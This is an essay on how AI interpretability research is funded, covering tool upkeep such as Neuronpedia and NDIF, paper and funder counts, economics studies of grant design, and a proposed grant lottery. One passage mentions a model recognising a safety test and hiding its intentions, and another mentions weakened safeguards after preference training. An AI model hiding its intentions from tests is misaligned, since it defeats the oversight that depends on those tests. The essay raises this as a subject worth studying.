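A free release from a large company can still create costs for others. Google released Gemma Scope without a browsable page for every feature, so the group behind Neuronpedia applied on Manifund for a grant to cover the computing needed to make them. According to the application, the group had finished only about 20% of the pages by then.

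Maintenance has the same funding problem as other public goods. If Neuronpedia saves each of fifty groups $20,000 a year, it is worth $1 million a year, four times the $250,000 Lin asked for. But no single group will pay $250,000 to save $20,000. Charging each group $5,000 would cover the cost, but it would put off students and newcomers, and Lin wanted the site to be free to all interpretability researchers.

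Developers also get little credit for maintaining tools. They can publish a paper about a new tool, but usually get only a few messages of thanks for updating an old one to work with current models. Lin writes that the Neuronpedia team's limited engineering time was holding back collaborations with researchers. The team published Neuronpedia's code partly so that those researchers could do more of the work themselves. Publishing it took about two months, during which the team put most major changes on hold.

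Funders could set aside money for some of a tool's upkeep when they first pay for it. A funder that spends $1.6 million on new autoencoders could reserve another $160,000 for hosting and support, and stop paying if nobody uses them. NDIF's four-year award suits this work better than a one-year project grant. But the award ends in 2028, and if nobody renews it, the papers that depend on NDIF's computers will be harder to check.

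### What outsiders can't study on open models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that most researchers worked on models far behind the best available. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. More capable open-weight models existed by then, so closed weights can't be the whole explanation. The largest models also need many expensive chips and engineers who know how to split a model across them.

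Shared computing can give researchers the computing power to study large models, but it can't make a company disclose a private one. NDIF offers DeepSeek R1 and Llama, but not Claude or GPT-6. The strongest models are closed, and researchers would most want to examine those for some problems, such as a model recognising a safety test and hiding its intentions. An outsider can study a weaker form of this behaviour in an open model, or train one to behave that way, but can't confirm that the closed model does it for the same reason.

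Some findings from open models probably carry over to closed ones. The harmful compliance in Olmo 2 was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version than in the 7-billion one, and Goodfire found weaker safeguards in models as large as 70 billion parameters after preference training on public data. A developer of a closed model would be wise to check its own training data for the same mistake. Only the developer can run that check, though, and outsiders may never learn the result.

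The access standard that Bau and colleagues want would extend NDIF's approach to closed models. Each model's owner would monitor the experiments and limit how much data could leave. This could work technically, since NDIF already separates the experiment from the model. The standard would not cover the training data or earlier copies of the model, so outsiders could look for the mechanism behind a bad answer but not for the training examples that led to it. Companies would also have to agree to the standard, and free software gives them no new incentive to do so.

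### When a free tool favours one method

A free tool makes one line of research cheaper than the others. Suppose a student has $20,000 for computing and two ideas. One uses Google's autoencoders and costs $5,000, while the other needs a tool nobody has built and costs $50,000. The student will choose the first even if the second is twice as likely to work. If a hundred students make the same choice, the field will learn a lot about sparse autoencoders but very little about the alternative.

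Default settings can narrow the research further. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends versions with about 262,000 features and a medium level of activity for most people who want to find features linked to a behaviour. This advice is useful for beginners, but if everyone follows it, a quirk of those versions could appear in dozens of papers and be mistaken for a fact about language models.

The second Gemma Scope release gives some grounds for concern because it made sparse autoencoders cheaper for everyone else just as Google DeepMind was losing enthusiasm for them. The company released this collection, which was far bigger than the first, after its interpretability team had made the method a lower priority. The release may simply have completed work that was already under way and that outsiders wanted.

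Free autoencoders also helped researchers discover the method's weaknesses. Lieberum and colleagues had called for tests of whether the approach was valid, and admitted that nobody agreed on how to measure an autoencoder's quality. Sparse autoencoders did badly in the AxBench comparison, which used the free ones from Gemma Scope. If each laboratory had trained its own, defenders could have blamed every bad result on poor training. When many groups examine the same public tool, they can find out that it works poorly much sooner than if each had a private one.

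The method still has uses. Bhalla and colleagues used it to suggest what a dataset might teach, then checked the suggestions by training models. In June 2026 Anthropic still called sparse autoencoders valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, though unwieldy. If 50 features are active for each token, a 500-token answer produces 25,000 readings. Members of Anthropic's fellows programme tried averaging the model's activity over the whole answer first, which would leave about 50. A judge model preferred the resulting features as a complete description of the text 77% of the time, but they were worse at telling one text from another. Other researchers can repeat the experiment because it used an open-weight Qwen model.

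The danger is smaller with tools that don't assume a particular method. NNsight can run probes, edits to single neurons and experiments that haven't been designed yet, and Olmo's training data will still be useful if researchers abandon sparse autoencoders. A funder that isn't sure which method will win has good reason to pay for such infrastructure first.

Neuronpedia has had to adapt more than once. It began as a game in which players wrote over 10,000 explanations of single neurons in a small model. In early 2024 it dropped the game and concentrated on sparse autoencoders. It has since added natural language autoencoders and other tools. Meanwhile, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic have gone back to studying single neurons.

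## Evidence that compares ways of funding research

NDIF counts 32 papers that used its remote computers, but some of the researchers would have found another way to do the work. Every funder has this difficulty, because crediting a grant with a result requires knowing what the researchers would have done without the money, which nobody can observe.

Comparing applicants who won grants with those who lost can overstate what the grants achieved, because funders try to pick the best applicants. Suppose winners each produce four sound explanations over the next three years, and losers each produce one. The grant seems to have added three. But if the winners would have produced three anyway, it added only one, and the other two reflect the funder's skill at picking applicants.

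### Who gets thanked in conference papers

A public dataset from 2026 links AI safety papers to the organisations and donors behind them. Its compilers collected all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each paper from its title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 papers as AI safety and then sorted these into 17 subjects. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers (28%).

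| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

If safety had kept its 2019 share, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers instead of 999.

The compilers also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked each match to separate an author's employer or sponsor from a passing mention. About 600 papers had a real link to at least one organisation, programme or funder on the list. A total of 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute.

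In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) did. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, while the number without a link grew 201-fold, from 4 to 804.

The 2019 figure is a poor starting point, because one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points. Judging by the totals, about a third of the papers from 2020 to 2025 had a link, so much of the fall seems to have come in 2026. The search itself might explain part of this sudden drop, for instance if the list lacks some newer organisations. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

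Errors in sorting the papers are harder to estimate. The 657 papers probably leave out some research that explains a model by its internals, because work on explainable AI went into a separate class with truthfulness and reliability. Automatic sorting can also miss many papers. A reader of an earlier study, *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, found that a language model's labels missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability papers. The researchers replied that they had reviewed and corrected the labels before using them, which is much harder to do with 55,794 papers.

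The conference papers also exclude much of the field's work, which appears in workshops, preprints and blog posts. Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own website, and its staff are listed as authors on only 51 of the safety papers, compared with 107 for Google DeepMind.

The compilers report funder credits only for safety research as a whole. If interpretability had the same share of Open Philanthropy's credits as it has of safety papers, it would account for about 34 of the 120. The true number could easily be half or double that, though someone could probably calculate it from the files the compilers released.

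Even with an exact count, we would know little about how much difference the money made. An acknowledgement may refer to a student's scholarship, some computing time or the whole project. MATS has the most papers of any research organisation on the list, with 48, but those papers don't necessarily acknowledge the donors who fund MATS. Papers with no link to a safety funder, including those by newcomers to the field, may still have had an ordinary government or university grant.

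### Two explanations for the same growth

A donor could read the falling share as a success, since a funder that wants to start a field should hope to become a small part of it. On this account, Open Philanthropy and a few others paid for safety research when hardly anyone else would. The work they funded trained students and produced methods, and researchers with ordinary jobs and grants then took up the subject.

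The field might have grown even without the funders' support. Safety's share of accepted papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous. Researchers had something new to study, and companies had a commercial reason to want them explained.

Some older evidence favours this second account. In a summary, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that interpretability research had been growing much faster since about 2017 and that the European Union had long been active in it. The faster growth began about four years before Open Philanthropy's 2021 open call. But DARPA's programme on explainable AI also began in 2017, so outside money may have supported the growth even if safety donors did not.

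The size of the boom also depends on what counts as safety. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, AI safety research grew by 312%, or about fourfold, from 2018 to 2023, but still made up only about 2% of AI research. The conference data show an elevenfold rise from 2019 to 2023.

Both accounts leave out the possibility that donors only made the field grow sooner. If the field would be one year behind without them, safety would have had 6.1% of the 2026 papers instead of 8.3%. That is about 270 fewer papers, well above the 150 with a link to a tracked organisation or funder. If donors had no effect, the 150 would overstate their contribution. The credits therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on what donors achieved.

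Another list of papers, the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, tried to build the missing comparison into its rules. One of its compilers considered some papers by Hendrycks borderline because people would probably have written them even if nobody worried about the safety of very powerful AI. Whether people would have written a paper anyway is the right sort of question, but answering it for each paper requires guessing the researchers' motives, and a funder needs to know the effect of its money.

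Citations could help separate the two accounts. If donors seeded the field, newcomers' papers should rely heavily on methods and tools from people the donors supported early. The dataset's compilers suggest this analysis as future work. Even finding that pattern wouldn't prove that donors seeded the field, because somebody else might have invented the same methods a little later.

### Long grants that forgive failure

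Economists have studied these questions with better data in other sciences. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit, chooses people rather than projects. It typically appoints them for five years and usually renews them at least once. Its first review is lenient, and a scientist it drops still gets two years of funding while looking for other support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, pays for a defined project, typically for three to five years, and is less forgiving of failure.

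Azoulay and his co-authors followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of runners-up, so they compared the appointees with 393 winners of early-career prizes, giving more weight to those with similar records. By their preferred estimate, an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%.

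The appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. People who take bigger risks should fail more often, so this counts against the idea that the institute merely picked future stars. But the institute's judges may have been good at spotting scientists who would have taken risks anyway.

The appointees also had more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar. A donor with a fixed budget therefore can't tell from this study whether one generous appointment is better than two ordinary grants.

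The timing of the difference may be the most useful finding for interpretability. The two groups performed about equally for three years, and the gap opened only after four or five. If AI Forge had run a similar comparison, its 12-month projects would have ended long before any difference appeared. Interpretability experiments are usually much quicker than experiments on mice, so a difference might appear sooner, but nobody has measured this.

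The freedom to change direction probably applies to interpretability research better than the exact length of the grant does. A team with a three-year grant for sparse autoencoders would have wanted that freedom in 2025. But the institute chose scientists who had already published at least one important paper without their mentors, and a field full of newcomers has few such people. The study also measures success mainly by citations, which are a weak guide to whether an explanation of a model is right.

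An interpretability funder could easily copy the institute's limit on how many papers its reviews consider. Appointees published 29 papers on average in their first five years but could submit only five for renewal. The funder could go further and ask each team for the one explanation it trusts most, then try to refute it.

### The price of a change in direction

Some funders want researchers to work on a chosen problem, as Schmidt Sciences does with deception. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated what it costs to attract them, using the NIH's requests for proposals on particular topics. It compared each request with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied.

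Scientists mostly applied for money to do work close to what they were already doing. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but mattered much less than similarity. An earlier version of Myers's study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that a funder would need to quadruple the money, at an extra cost of about $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers considers a small change.

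At that price, the largest grant in Schmidt's call on deception would get one scientist to change research topic slightly for one year. The call would mostly attract people who already study something similar, some of whom would have done the work without the funding.

Changing direction probably costs less in interpretability than in biology. A biologist may need new animals and equipment, while someone who moves from robustness to interpretability mostly needs new code, much of which is free. The conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, up from 101 two years earlier. Many people must therefore have moved into safety research quickly, though many of them could be students who had no earlier subject to leave. The loss of pay is larger, however, for a researcher who could work on capabilities at an AI company than for a biologist who switches from one disease to another.

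Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the high switching costs.

### Small first grants and open questions

When a funder ranks its applicants, the lowest-ranked company to get a grant and the highest-ranked one to miss out should be very similar. If they then perform differently, the grant is the likely reason.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) studied a US Department of Energy grant programme for small companies. Winning a first grant, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), reported a rise from 10% to 19%. Patents and revenue also increased. The effects were larger for companies short of cash, and probably didn't come from the award signalling a company's quality.

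Winners could then apply for a second grant of about $1 million, which had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents. In the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell attributes this partly to which winners applied. Almost 40% of first-round winners did not apply, and a disproportionate number of those had already found venture capital. The programme's conditions, including a rule against changing business strategy, put them off.

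The department could have made six or seven small grants for the price of one large one. This gives some support for starting with small grants in interpretability, at least for university groups that lack computing resources, but it doesn't support a grant to a well-funded company like Goodfire. Raising venture capital is also a poor sign that an interpretability company understands a model, since investors may back explanations that are persuasive but wrong. The results may not generalise even among companies. The slides for *The causal effects of R&D grants* contrast Howell's positive result with an earlier study of the same type, in a limited geographical area, that found no effect.

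Howell and three colleagues also compared two kinds of contest at the US Air Force. In the traditional kind, officials specify the technology they want, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In the open kind, companies propose anything they think the Air Force needs. Winning an open contest made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology and increased the company's venture capital and patenting, while winning a traditional one had no measurable effect on any of these. Part of the difference arose because open contests drew younger companies with less experience of defence contracts, but open awards had larger effects even among companies that entered both kinds.

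The open contests seem to work because companies know of opportunities that officials don't. Interpretability funders often lack this knowledge too, which favours letting applicants choose the question, as UKRI does, over giving them a list of challenges, as AI Forge does. A funder that leaves the question open can still set a strict test. It could let a team study any behaviour, provided the team predicts what edits to the model will do before trying them.

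In another of Howell's studies, when federal research money for university scientists fell, their chance of appearing as inventors on a patent doubled, and they published fewer papers, especially basic and highly cited ones. Private companies had replaced some of the lost money and kept more of the results for themselves. Interpretability researchers seldom patent their work, but a company can still keep findings private, as the terms of Goodfire's work inside OpenAI allow.

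### Opening up mice and genes

In the late 1990s the NIH reached agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compares research that built on those mice with research on other engineered mice, before and after the change. If, for example, citations to the first group rise from 10 to 15 a year while citations to the second rise from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the agreements is three extra citations a year.

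Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, reports that an earlier version of the study found a 20–40% rise in citations relative to the unaffected mice. According to AcaWiki's *Of mice and academics*, most of the extra citations came from researchers who hadn't cited that mouse paper before. These researchers also explored more varied questions, and scientists didn't create fewer new mice.

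Williams studied the race to sequence the human genome. The company Celera was the first to sequence 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the data. It restricted their use by contract for up to two years, until the public Human Genome Project sequenced them again. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for it and negotiate a licence for any product. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in the same year.

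Because Celera's genes might have been less interesting, Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased when the restriction ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer did worse. All the comparisons suggested that the restriction reduced later research and products by roughly 20–30%, and the loss continued after the restriction ended.

Yet exclusive rights don't always hold research back. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and found that on average the patents had no important effect on later work, possibly because a patent discloses what it protects, so other scientists can at least read about it.

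Outsiders can't run interpretability experiments on a closed AI model at all, so it is more like a mouse that nobody will lend than a patented gene. Two years is also most of a model's useful life, so even a temporary restriction could rule out most outside work on it. Both points suggest that openness would help interpretability at least as much as it helped genetics. But researchers who can't study Claude can study Olmo or Qwen, so some of the research would move to another model rather than be lost.

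The finding that scientists kept making new mice is less reassuring for AI. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has more to lose from sharing it than a university laboratory has from sharing a mouse, and it may also worry about misuse. Williams suggests that society might have been better off if a public body had bought Celera's rights with a one-off payment and lifted the restrictions on the genes. A foundation could similarly buy and release a company's trained interpretability tools or an old model, if the company would sell and the release were safe.

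### Medals for farm machines

The best historical evidence on prizes concerns farm inventions such as ploughs and reapers. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses records of 15,032 inventions that competed for prizes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939.

Sponsors like to offer prizes in subjects that are already moving fast, which can make the prizes look more effective than they are. But from 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a schedule it had adopted in 1855, so the timing of a prize did not depend on which inventions were about to appear.

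In those 17 years, offering a gold medal increased patents in the relevant category by 12–16%, while doubling the cash prize increased them by less than 1%. Inventors don't seem to have left other fields to compete for the prizes. Over the whole century, though, the effect on patents wasn't statistically significant, so the case for prizes depends heavily on those years.

Medals probably worked because they helped winners sell machines. The average cash prize was only about a third of the price of one machine, but a winner could advertise the society's approval to every farmer in the country. Farmers had good reason to trust that approval, since the judges tested reapers during a real harvest and measured how hard a horse had to pull each plough.

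A company that sells diagnoses of AI models could use a medal in the same way, if hidden tests made the medal credible. A student could use one to get a job. But a medal wouldn't attract customers for the developer of a general method that anyone can copy, so recognition may do the least to encourage the research that companies are most likely to neglect.

Other prizes from the period were less successful. According to *Prestige and Profit*, inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it and ignored the prizes of the Royal Society of Arts, which at first refused to reward patented inventions. The agricultural society had no such rule, but Nesta, a British innovation charity, recounts that nobody won the society's £1,000 prize in 1852 for a substitute for guano, an expensive imported fertiliser.

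### A trial with a lottery

None of these studies measures whether an explanation of an AI model is right, and only an experiment on interpretability funding could show which funding terms produce more explanations that hold up when tested. Howell notes that people who run funding programmes are usually reluctant to experiment. With a lottery among near-tied applicants, they would give up relatively little control, because they would still choose all the projects they feel sure about.

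Suppose an open call attracts 400 teams. Reviewers accept 40 outright, reject 200 and can't confidently rank the other 160. The funder picks 80 of those 160 by lottery and gives each a $150,000 grant. The 80 teams that win and the 80 that lose should be alike on average in talent and ambition, so later differences between them beyond what chance would produce come from the grants.

Eighteen months later, every team in both groups would submit the explanation it trusts most, along with predictions about the effects of edits to an open-weight model. Testers who don't know which teams had grants would make edits that no team has seen, compare each team's method with a simple alternative, and run the method on a scrambled copy of the model. A second group of testers would repeat a sample of the tests. The organisers would have to remove names and acknowledgements before testing, and a tester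 might still recognise a well-known team's style.

The table shows how many teams each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that 20% of teams without a grant would pass the tests.

| Share that pass with a grant | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 36 |
| 40% | About 80 |
| 30% | About 290 |

A trial with 80 teams in each group could detect a doubling of the success rate but would probably miss a smaller improvement. Finding 160 near-tied teams would be difficult for a single funder. DARPA, for example, received nearly 130 responses to its request about AI Forge, which covers three subjects. Several funders might have to pool their applicants and agree on the same tests.

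The grants would cost $12 million, which the funders presumably meant to spend anyway. If testing each team's explanation costs $20,000, and each team without a grant gets $10,000 for taking part, the trial would add $4 million to that. This is a lot for a small foundation, but only 0.4% of what Coefficient plans to give in 2026.

Paying the losing teams matters because if only the most successful of them submitted anything, the grants would look less useful than they were. The funders should also count a missing submission as a failure and record what other money each team received. If most of the losing teams found another funder and did the same work, the trial would correctly show that the grants added little. A free tool from a winning team would be harder to deal with, because losing teams might use it to pass the tests, which would hide some of the grant's benefit.

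The same lottery could compare grant terms. Half of the 80 winners might get their money for a defined one-year project, while the others get the same amount over three years and can change their plans freely. With 40 teams in each half, only a very large difference would show up, such as a success rate of 60% against 30%. Azoulay and his colleagues saw no benefit from long grants until the fourth or fifth year, so a funder that stopped counting after 18 months could easily conclude too soon that they don't work.

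Paper and citation counts shouldn't decide which way of funding research works better. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* argues that too many studies of science funding rely on citations or patents, and calls for detailed records of where researchers end up working. In interpretability, such records would show whether a grant kept someone in the field or only paid for a few months of work before they joined a company's capabilities team.

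Funders who won't use a lottery could still keep their reviewers' scores and compare applicants who narrowly missed with those who narrowly won. Azoulay and his colleagues couldn't make that comparison because they had no information on the institute's runners-up. UKRI will have a ranked list from its current call, but with perhaps 20 winners, it would need to combine the results with those of later calls.

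A lottery among teams can't show whether early money starts a whole field, because the important effects would be on people who never applied. To test that, a funder could copy the agricultural society's rotation by listing 20 neglected questions, funding them in random order, and counting how much work each one attracts from researchers it doesn't pay. Twenty questions is a small sample, and AI companies might take up some of them partway through. But if outsiders repeatedly began working on a question soon after its turn came, and not before, the funder would have much better evidence that its money had drawn them in than a list of acknowledgements can give.
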